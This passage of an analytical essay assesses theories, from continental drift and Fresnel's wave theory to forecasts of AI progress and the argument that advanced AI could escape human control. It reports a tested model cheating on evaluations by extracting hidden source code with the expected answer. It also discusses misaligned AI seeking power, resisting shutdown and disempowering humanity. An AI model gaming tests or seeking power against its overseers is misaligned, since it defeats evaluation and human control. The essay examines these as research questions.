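| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching coasts | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
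| No reliable measurement of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| American data on the crust | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The ratios multiply to 81. Fano and Macchia start by giving drift a probability of only 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 81 raises the odds to 81 to 19, which is a probability of 81 per cent. They conclude that it was not rational to reject drift and at least rational to pursue it.

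The result is less secure than it looks. If one of the first three kinds of evidence adds nothing to the other two, the probability falls to 32 per cent. If drift starts with a probability of 1 per cent instead of 5, it reaches only 45 per cent. The table also has no separate row for Jeffreys's objection to the forces.

The ratio in the measurement row, however, may be too low. If the continents were moving at a few centimetres a year, nobody in 1930 could have measured it, so the lack of a measurement was about equally likely whether or not drift was true. Changing that ratio to 1 raises the final figure to 97 per cent. A low ratio is right only for fast drift like that Wegener proposed for Greenland, so the result depends on which version of the theory one is judging.

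These numbers are too uncertain to show that geologists should have accepted drift. But even a 32 per cent probability is more than enough to justify further research on a theory that would change the whole of geology. In 2012, Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber also argued, without using probabilities, that drift was worth pursuing in the first half of the twentieth century and that it was irrational to dismiss it as unworthy of pursuit.

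Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, doubts that scientists accepted the theory only because good evidence finally persuaded them. He thinks the explanation must also include the social groups involved and the wider culture. These may well explain some of the delay in accepting it. But the evidence of 1966 could still be better than the evidence of 1930, whatever persuaded any particular geologist.

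### Fresnel's bright spot

Augustin Fresnel's theory of light would have done much better on the four criteria than Wegener's, but part of it was badly wrong. Fresnel, a French engineer, held that light is a wave in the ether, an invisible medium that fills space. In 1818 he entered a French Academy of Sciences competition on diffraction, the way light spreads when it passes an edge.

One of the judges, Siméon-Denis Poisson, favoured the rival theory that light consists of particles. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, there would be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and saw the spot.

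Fresnel then gave his own explanation, which needs little mathematics. Divide the wave passing outside the disc into rings, so that light from each ring reaches the centre of the shadow half a wave out of step with light from the next. Neighbouring rings then partly cancel. If the rings contribute amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, the total is:

a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄ + … = a₁/2 + (a₁/2 − a₂ + a₃/2) + (a₃/2 − a₄ + a₅/2) + …

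Neighbouring rings contribute almost equal amounts, so each bracket is close to zero. The most distant rings contribute almost nothing, which leaves about half of a₁. Without the disc, the same reasoning gives half the contribution of a ring at the centre, which is nearly the same amount when the disc is small. The centre of the shadow should therefore be about as bright as it would be with no disc.

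This was a definite prediction of where the spot would be and how bright it would look. It was also risky, because anyone who thought of light as particles travelling in straight lines would expect darkness there. Two French astronomers had reported such a spot a century earlier, but people had forgotten it, and Fresnel did not use it to build his theory. His calculations also agreed closely with his measurements of the bands at the edges of other shadows.

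Some objections to the wave theory of light were harder to answer. In 1821 Fresnel explained polarisation by proposing that light waves vibrate from side to side. Such waves seemed to need a medium that resists bending, as a solid does, yet the planets pass through the ether without slowing down. A reasonable judge in the 1820s might have marked the theory strong on definiteness, warrant and evidence, and fair on its answers to objections. Those marks are better than continental drift's in 1930 on every criterion, and good enough for many people to accept the theory.

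The ether later proved to be a mistake, and Laudan lists it among the things that successful theories wrongly postulated. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether but found no sign of it, and in 1905 Einstein showed that physics could do without the ether.

A careful judge could have assessed the wave and the ether separately. A wave that needed no medium would produce the same bright spot as a wave in the ether, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. Arago's experiment was therefore excellent evidence for waves but no evidence about the ether. However, hardly anyone in 1819 could have imagined a wave without a medium, so a judge would probably not have thought to make the comparison.

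The bright spot also shows how hard it is to follow Psillos's advice and believe only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. *Predictive success, partial truth and duhemian realism* (Leconte, 2017) compares Fresnel's and Poisson's derivations of the spot. Fresnel measured the brightness of light by the speed of moving ether particles, while Poisson needed only the size of the wave, regardless of what it travelled through. That suggests the ether was not necessary. But Fresnel derived the spot without certain equations of his own that Poisson relied on and physicists still use, so by the same reasoning those equations were not necessary either.

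Leconte adds that both derivations ignore light from very distant parts of the wave, and he regards this as a fiction that both need. This seems less worrying, because physicists can leave out a tiny contribution without claiming that it doesn't exist. The problem of the two derivations is harder to dismiss, because someone in 1819 who wanted to believe only what the prediction required would have had to choose which derivation to trust.

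### What two cases cannot show

We cannot estimate from drift and the ether how often a theory with poor marks turns out to be largely right, or one with good marks partly wrong. Both cases are famous because their outcomes were surprising, and anyone choosing with hindsight could easily find two in which the criteria did well.

Laudan says that a proper historical test of whether success is a sign of truth would require "extensive sifting of the historical record", and so would a test of these criteria. Researchers would have to draw a random sample of theories disputed in, say, 1900, and have them graded by judges who did not know what happened next. Suppose that 60 out of 100 theories with strong profiles turned out to be largely right, compared with 10 out of 100 with weak profiles. The profiles would then be very useful, although the sample would still include forty theories that failed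 despite strong profiles and ten that, like Wegener's, were largely right despite weak ones.

Such a study would be difficult to run well. Every geologist knows what happened to drift, and that knowledge affects what seems important about 1930. Holmes's currents are in the table above partly because his idea turned out to be roughly right. Theories that failed are also easier to forget, and people who remember Wegener but forget the failures will overestimate the next outsider's chance of being right. The idea that the continents separated because the Earth expanded explains many of the same facts about coasts and fossils, and a few geologists worked on it for decades, but it was wrong. The astronomer William Pickering's 1907 suggestion that the Atlantic opened when the Moon tore away from the Earth was also wrong.

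Historians also disagree about what happened in the cases they know best. In the usual story, the bright spot won the French Academy over to the wave theory, but according to the Académie des sciences, some historians think this story is embellished and that far fewer members changed their minds. *State of the field*, a review of research on novel predictions, notes that scholars have reinterpreted such examples so many times that it is hard to tell whether scientists gave novel predictions any special credit. The bright spot can still illustrate a risky prediction, but it is poor evidence that such predictions persuade scientists.

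## How mature are forecasts of AI progress?

The dispute over how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve is still unresolved, unlike the one over continental drift. A forecast of AI progress has two parts, a model, such as a trend line, and a dated claim derived from it, such as "an AI system will be able to do a month of a programmer's work by the spring of 2027". Either part can be wrong when the other is right, because a sound model can give the wrong date if one input is wrong, and a worthless model can give the right date by luck.

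### Three definitions of AGI

The dates people quote most are for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and revise forecasts, has two questions about AGI, each with its own resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, used a third definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

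| Source | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, scores 90 per cent on a test of ambiguous pronouns, beats three quarters of students on the SAT mathematics exam, and learns to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, assembles a complicated model car from instructions, averages 90 per cent on exam questions from dozens of subjects, and solves 90 per cent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt | October 2032 |
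| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

The Metaculus dates are from July 2026, when about 1,800 people had answered one question and about 1,900 the other. If they were largely the same people, most of the four-year gap between the two dates must come from the questions' different definitions. The model car task could account for much of the gap, since it requires robotics and the easier question doesn't.

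The gap of 15 to 18 years between Metaculus and the institute's panel is harder to explain, because they differ in both definition and forecasters. Wording alone could produce a gap that large. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the survey asked about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The institute could find out how much its definition matters by asking its panel Metaculus's questions.

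The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median panellist gave that only an 80 per cent chance, and 2050 is the median date if it happens. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). She would reach even odds at a later date, when the conditional probability had risen to 62.5 per cent.

Metaculus's criteria come close to passing the clairvoyance test. However, the easier question requires a system to have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which is hard to guarantee for a system that has learned from much of the internet. The criteria can also miss what most people want to know, since a system could transform several professions and still not count because nobody had tested it on an old video game. The institute's definition is closer to what people want to know, but somebody has to decide who is at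 the 90th percentile of judges or novelists, so the answer depends on whether most of the panel agrees that AGI exists. A clairvoyant could count those votes, but the panel members might mean different things by AGI.

### What would break the trend?

Many forecasters start from the 50 per cent time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon indicates how difficult a task the system can complete, not how long the system works. A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

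METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experienced programmers and security specialists to attempt tasks that a computer can mark, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In terms of odds, the curve is:

odds of success = (h / t)ᵏ

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the odds of success are even on a 16-hour task, 4 to 1 (80 per cent) on a 4-hour task, and 1 to 4 (20 per cent) on a 64-hour task.

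METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, after adding more tasks, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, which is a little over four months. If d is the doubling time, the time the horizon takes to grow from h₀ to h₁ is:

months needed = d × log₂(h₁ / h₀)

In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.38 doublings from 16. Those doublings would take 13.5 months if the horizon doubles every four months and about 24 if it doubles every seven. Counting from March 2026, a system with a horizon of a working month would arrive in the spring of 2027 on the faster trend and in the spring of 2028 on the slower one.

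Longer horizons on new models would support the trend, but a forecaster who extends it also has to say what evidence would count against it. The horizon would reach about 215 hours by the end of June 2027 if it doubled every four months, and about 71 hours if it doubled every seven. Someone who relies on the faster trend could say now that she will abandon it if no public model has passed 100 hours by that date. She would also have to specify how many tasks of that length METR must have timed people doing, and how she will judge the trend if METR stops publishing.

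Even if the trend continues unbroken, we can't infer anything about AGI from it unless we assume that a system able to finish month-long programming tasks could also do most other intellectual work. This assumption is an intermediate claim, like the plumber's claim about joints of the same make, and more data from METR's tasks cannot make up for doubts about it.

### How good are the measurements?

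METR no longer has enough long tasks to measure the best AI systems reliably. Its January set had only 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them, relying on estimates for the rest (METR 2026). Since May 2026, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the extrapolation to a working month has to start from about there.

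Cheating has made matters worse. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends heavily on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
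|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule moves this model along the trend by about a year and a half, which is longer than the extrapolated trend takes to rise from 16 hours to 167.

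The doubling time is better supported than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope, so a factor of 2.3 would move the forecast date by about five months either way on the faster trend. The analyst could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

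Human task time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress in the series less impressive than it looked. It matters less for recent models, because difficulty rises almost regularly with human time above half an hour.

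Another line of evidence gives a similar speed. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates that the best score rises by 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports. Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80 per cent horizon has come with a rise of about five points, so these rates imply a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months respectively. This agreement is less impressive than that among Perrin's thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number, because the five-point rule comes from METR's own results and both measures rely on tasks that a computer can mark.

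In November 2026, METR tried to reduce that reliance with new evaluations that include much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, for instance, its staff found none of the tests useful.

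### How have earlier forecasts done?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check against events. It describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent, with figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. In the scenario, the leading AI company has a superhuman AI programmer by March 2027.

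In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in the spring of 2028. They may have graded themselves leniently, but anyone can check the grades because the scenario gave numbers.

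Some readers had started checking earlier, in August 2025. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that the scenario had predicted that the best score on a benchmark of software repairs would rise from about 64 per cent to 85 by the end of that month. The actual best score had reached 75, so it had risen about half as much as predicted. Another commenter read the authors' graph as putting the 80 per cent time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. OpenAI's new GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes, which he called strong evidence against their model.

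He was right that no model would reach four hours that year. But Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A prediction that looked hopeless in August had come true by the spring, a few months late, so how accurate a forecast looks depends a good deal on when it is judged.

The later part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the newest evidence on this is more favourable to the scenario. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that scores on the company's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.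 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

That comparison is loose because the scenario gives a multiplier for research on algorithms, while METR measured growth in test scores. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speed-up to greater spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

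Expert panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, put the probability at 2.3 per cent, and specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. That result favours the specialists by a likelihood ratio of 3.7, though a forecast of 50 per cent would have been more accurate than either group's. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

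Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers in Grace's survey moved their date for machines doing every task from 2060 to 2047. Even specialists can be too cautious about a single year. Mowshowitz notes that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's full range for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times, so his forecast was probably too low, but only just outside that range.

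Older forecasts that expected progress too soon are also easy to find. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The recent underestimates of progress are a reason to shift an expert panel's dates somewhat earlier, but they don't show by how much, because AI can do well on a benchmark years before it can do the jobs the benchmark resembles.

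### Is half the time good enough?

Critics of METR's measure object that a system that fails half the time is not much use. An engineer wants to know how long a task can be while failure stays rare. On the curve above, a system with a 16-hour horizon and k equal to 1 would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

METR replies that it can't measure 99 per cent reliability accurately without many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks would distort the result. It adds that the horizons at 50 and 80 per cent reliability have grown at similar rates, so it expects similar growth at higher levels. This is a good answer for METR's own tasks.

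Real work may be different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed its researchers' tasks unaided. Between March and October, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35. Placing each band at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fitting the odds formula gives these rough values:

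| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Each curve is fitted to only two points, so the fit can't be tested, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that reliability will grow as fast as the 50 per cent horizon.

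### Are the tasks too tidy?

Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge that nobody has written down. METR concedes that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most jobs, and compares its human times to those of a new employee or contractor, who lacks the context of someone who knows the project. It also found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automated tests score it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two highest scorers on Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

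Naam calculates an 80 per cent horizon of about nine minutes for real tasks at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting scores on the capabilities index into METR horizons gives estimates 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Defenders of the trend can reply that a constant gap between the real horizon and the benchmark horizon only causes a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, and METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields that started from different levels. Naam answers that the gap is widening because the real horizon is growing more slowly than the benchmark horizon. OpenAI's figures support him at 80 per cent reliability but support his opponents at 50 per cent. Another year of such figures, preferably from more than one company and with the same mix of tasks,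 would do more to settle whether the gap is constant than any new benchmark.

### Will computing power run short?

*AI 2027* assumes that whatever has driven recent progress will continue, as does any forecast that extends METR's trend. One likely cause of that progress is reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that succeeded more likely. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget.

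Suppose a company's total computing power for training quadruples every year, and over two years the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1 to 50 per cent. The computing power used for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold (16 × 50), or about 28-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so growth soon falls to about fourfold a year. If the horizon had been growing because of the shift to reinforcement learning, it should then grow more slowly.

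METR's staff saw no evidence at Anthropic of a serious shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress within the next twelve months. They have little confidence in this conclusion because they changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it. By November 2026, the predicted slowdown had not appeared on tasks a computer can mark, which is a better reply. But the prediction runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong.

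### The curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed attack on *AI 2027* came in June 2025 from a blogger and physicist who writes as titotal. One of the scenario's timeline models gave a large weight to a curve that rises faster than an exponential, with each doubling of the time horizon taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, all the doublings together take:

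d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

If d is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 seconds. The measurement that was supposed to anchor the forecast therefore has surprisingly little influence on the date. titotal also complained that the forecasters had given little justification for this shape, that their model fitted earlier data badly, and that a curve they had shown to the public was not the one the model produced.

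Eli Lifland, who was chiefly responsible for the timelines, accepted several of the corrections and revised the model, but defended the shape of the curve. He argued that a skilled person can keep working on a project of almost any length by noticing and repairing mistakes, so a system that learned to do this equally well would have no limit on METR's scale, and the curve would have to bend upwards before then. This is a reasonable argument that the curve will bend if AI ever matches people at long projects, but it doesn't establish when. METR had compared several curves on data up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which, like the curve Lifland defended, reaches infinity at a fixed date.

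The authors replaced the model at the end of 2025 with one that gave later dates. They conceded errors in public and their changes produced new predictions, which is a creditable record by the standards for answering objections. The steep curve at the end of the scenario is still the part with the least evidence.

### The same test for slow progress

Forecasts of slow progress seldom get this much scrutiny. The best known is the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2025. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms and public bodies take a long time to reorganise their work around a new invention, however quickly it improves.

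"Decades" has no agreed threshold, and the view is compatible with almost any result on METR's tasks, so benchmarks can hardly refute it or, when they disappoint, give it much support. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says that people who think AI is a normal technology prefer market indicators, but these are hard to use as a test. A successful sale of shares in an AI company is about as likely if investors expect a useful new product as if they expect machines to replace most workers, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

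Supporters could make the claim much more definite by predicting, for example, that output per hour worked in the United States will not grow by more than 4 per cent a year in any three consecutive years before 2035. Growth has usually been about half that or less, but people who expect AGI around 2030 should disagree with the prediction, so it would test the claim.

The evidence from real work at OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI fits this view fairly well. Its supporters have more difficulty answering an objection about AI research. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not stop AI from speeding up its own development, because that requires only a few companies to adopt it, and they already have. By October 2026 OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Supporters can point out that OpenAI's researchers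 still credited people with most of the central ideas in their latest models. This is a fair reply for now, but it would fail if that changed, so supporters should say in advance what share of the ideas would have to come from AI to change their minds.

### A profile of each forecast

These are reasonable verdicts at the end of November 2026:

| | METR's trend, extended to a working month | *AI 2027* | Expert panel: AGI around 2050 | "Normal technology" |
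|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definiteness | Strong: hours and dates, given a fixed rule on cheating | Strong: dated figures for many quantities | Fair: a demanding definition, but the panel decides | Weak: "decades", with no threshold |
| Warrant | Fair: a clear model, but no agreed breaking point | Fair: a published model whose steepest part has little justification | Weak: a median of many people's unstated models | Fair: a clear account of slow adoption, but few observations would count against it |
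| Evidence | Fair: a long series, unreliable above 16 hours | Fair: behind schedule in 2025, closer in 2026, and only indirect evidence for the later stages | Weak: similar panels have underestimated progress | Fair: disappointing results on real work, but rapid adoption in AI companies |
| Answers to objections | Fair: METR concedes that its tasks are tidy, and the gap with real work is in dispute | Fair: the authors corrected errors and replaced the model | Weak: panellists have different reasons, so there is no common reply | Fair: a good reply about benchmarks, a provisional one about AI research |

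The verdicts on METR's trend apply only to software tasks that a computer can mark. If a forecaster uses the same trend to predict when AGI will arrive, the rating for definiteness drops to fair because she has to choose one of the three definitions. The rating for evidence drops to weak because nobody has yet measured how month-long programming tasks relate to the rest of human work.

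## How mature is the argument that advanced AI will escape human control?

Some researchers argue that people would permanently lose control of very capable AI. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals by hand, so it may end up with goals they did not want. Researchers call such a system misaligned. Whatever its goals were, it could pursue them better with more money and computing power, and probably could not pursue them at all if someone switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to seek power over people, and it might succeed if it were much better than people at planning and persuasion.

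Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book both defend this argument, but they state it very differently.

### Six premises and a title

Carlsmith was an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, he broke the route to catastrophe by 2070 into steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them. *AI probability trees* also goes through his figures:

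| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best people at advanced tasks, makes plans and has an accurate picture of the world | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
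| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, which is why Carlsmith could multiply them. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10, and he no longer fully endorses the original figures. Raising only two of the probabilities, those for the difficulty of alignment and for permanent disempowerment, from 40 to 60 per cent would more than double the original estimate, to about 12 per cent.

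A list like this makes it easy to see where two people disagree. The premise about damage is also fairly definite, because a clairvoyant could add up the losses, though he would have to decide which resulted from an AI system's pursuit of power. The premise about difficulty is vaguer. If a developer had to spend an extra tenth of her budget on alignment, some people would call that "much harder" and others wouldn't.

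Soares objected that making catastrophe depend on one chain of steps is misleading, because it could come about in many ways. The estimate does depend heavily on which steps are chosen. If someone instead assumed that six things must all go right for people to keep control, and gave each a 90 per cent chance, the same method would put the chance of losing control at 47 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), state their claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every kind of thinking. They limit the claim to superintelligence built with anything like present methods, and they give no date. According to a summary by S.K., a LessWrong user, they argue that intelligence is the source of humanity's power and that nobody understands AI systems well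 enough to know why they act as they do. They also argue that training gives these systems goals that only roughly match the intended ones, so a superintelligence would come into conflict with humanity and win.

The outcome in the title, everyone's death, is very definite, but the condition, that someone builds a superintelligence, is less so. Suppose that in 2035 an AI system does nearly all intellectual work better than people and has harmed nobody. Critics would say that the book was wrong, and its supporters could reply that the system was not yet a superintelligence. If they used the word only for systems that had already taken over, their claim would be true by definition. They could prevent this by listing now the abilities that would make a system a superintelligence.

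### What a "p(doom)" leaves out

People often sum up their view in a single figure, their "p(doom)", the probability they give to a catastrophe caused by AI. "Doom" doesn't specify an outcome, a date or a condition, so the figure is less definite than it sounds.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose using "existential risk" mainly for the risk of extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. The choice of definition can change a person's estimate of the risk. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, put the chance of literal extinction below 50 per cent but thought something comparably bad was more likely than not.

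Carlsmith's 5 per cent allows for the chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070. If we assume that they are feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them, his other four premises give about 10 per cent. So two people who share all his opinions could report 5 and 10 per cent and think they disagree. A forecaster who expects governments to halt AI development will also give a lower figure than one who doesn't, even if both think the technology is equally dangerous.

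The economics writer and AI researcher Matthew Barnett stated his disagreement with MIRI more clearly in 2024, by comparing probabilities. He thought several people there put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 per cent if there was no global pause, and he put it below 20 per cent.

Speakers also leave many definitions unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitions unstated, compared with 9 per cent of their claims about present facts. Written arguments may leave less unstated, because people choose their words less carefully in conversation.

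### Can anything count against the argument in time?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the sharpest criticism of the book's warrant in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have an interest in the answer. They agree that demanding evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable, but they think a theory about how training shapes goals should make predictions about the systems developers have already trained. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

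That is a reasonable demand, but it is somewhat at odds with another of their complaints. They write that the theory would most naturally predict that we would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely, if ever, do. If so, the theory is testable and has done badly. Their position makes more sense if they are accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining away each failed prediction afterwards.

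The book argues that chatbots seem friendly because developers trained them until they sounded friendly. This is a good undercutting defeater for what chatbots say about themselves. A system with good goals and a system with strange ones would both have learned to say that they were friendly, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. However, we trust the colleague because we have known many people and almost none of them were poisoners, and nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligent systems.

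S.K. adds that no current system could survive without people, so even one with the goal of taking over would gain nothing by trying. MIRI wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that nobody can really demonstrate the capabilities it worries about most until it is too late, though it supported demonstrating their precursors.

These replies make good behaviour weaker evidence against the theory, but supporters who cite bad behaviour as evidence for it still have to count good behaviour as some evidence against it. One good result hardly matters, but many independent ones add up, as do digs that find no fossils.

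People on LessWrong had argued about this for years. In the comments on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a user called 1a3orn compared the argument to a prediction that an asteroid will hit the Earth. Before we all moved underground, we would expect the person making the prediction to say where in the sky it would appear.

Another user replied that people worried about AI had made many successful predictions, such as that AI would be general and act as an agent, and that companies would sacrifice safety to win a race. But commenters pointed out that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made several of the same predictions in the 1990s. These successes are good evidence against people who thought AI would never amount to much, but much weaker evidence against optimists who also expected powerful AI. The user who listed the predictions made a similar distinction with the example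 of a dog in a burning room. Someone who says the fire will kill the dog makes different testable predictions from someone who expects the fire to go out, but not from someone who expects it to spread and somehow spare the dog.

Barnett raised the complaint again in 2024, in the comments on MIRI's strategy. Kokotajlo answered that a theory is falsifiable only relative to another theory, and that this relation is symmetric. If "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will not" predict the same events until it is too late, the optimists' theory is as untestable as the pessimists'.

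He is right about two theories like that. Every observation before the end has a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither side can use the lack of a test to show that the other is wrong. But neither side can gain confidence from those observations either. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of either theory needs a good reason other than those observations.

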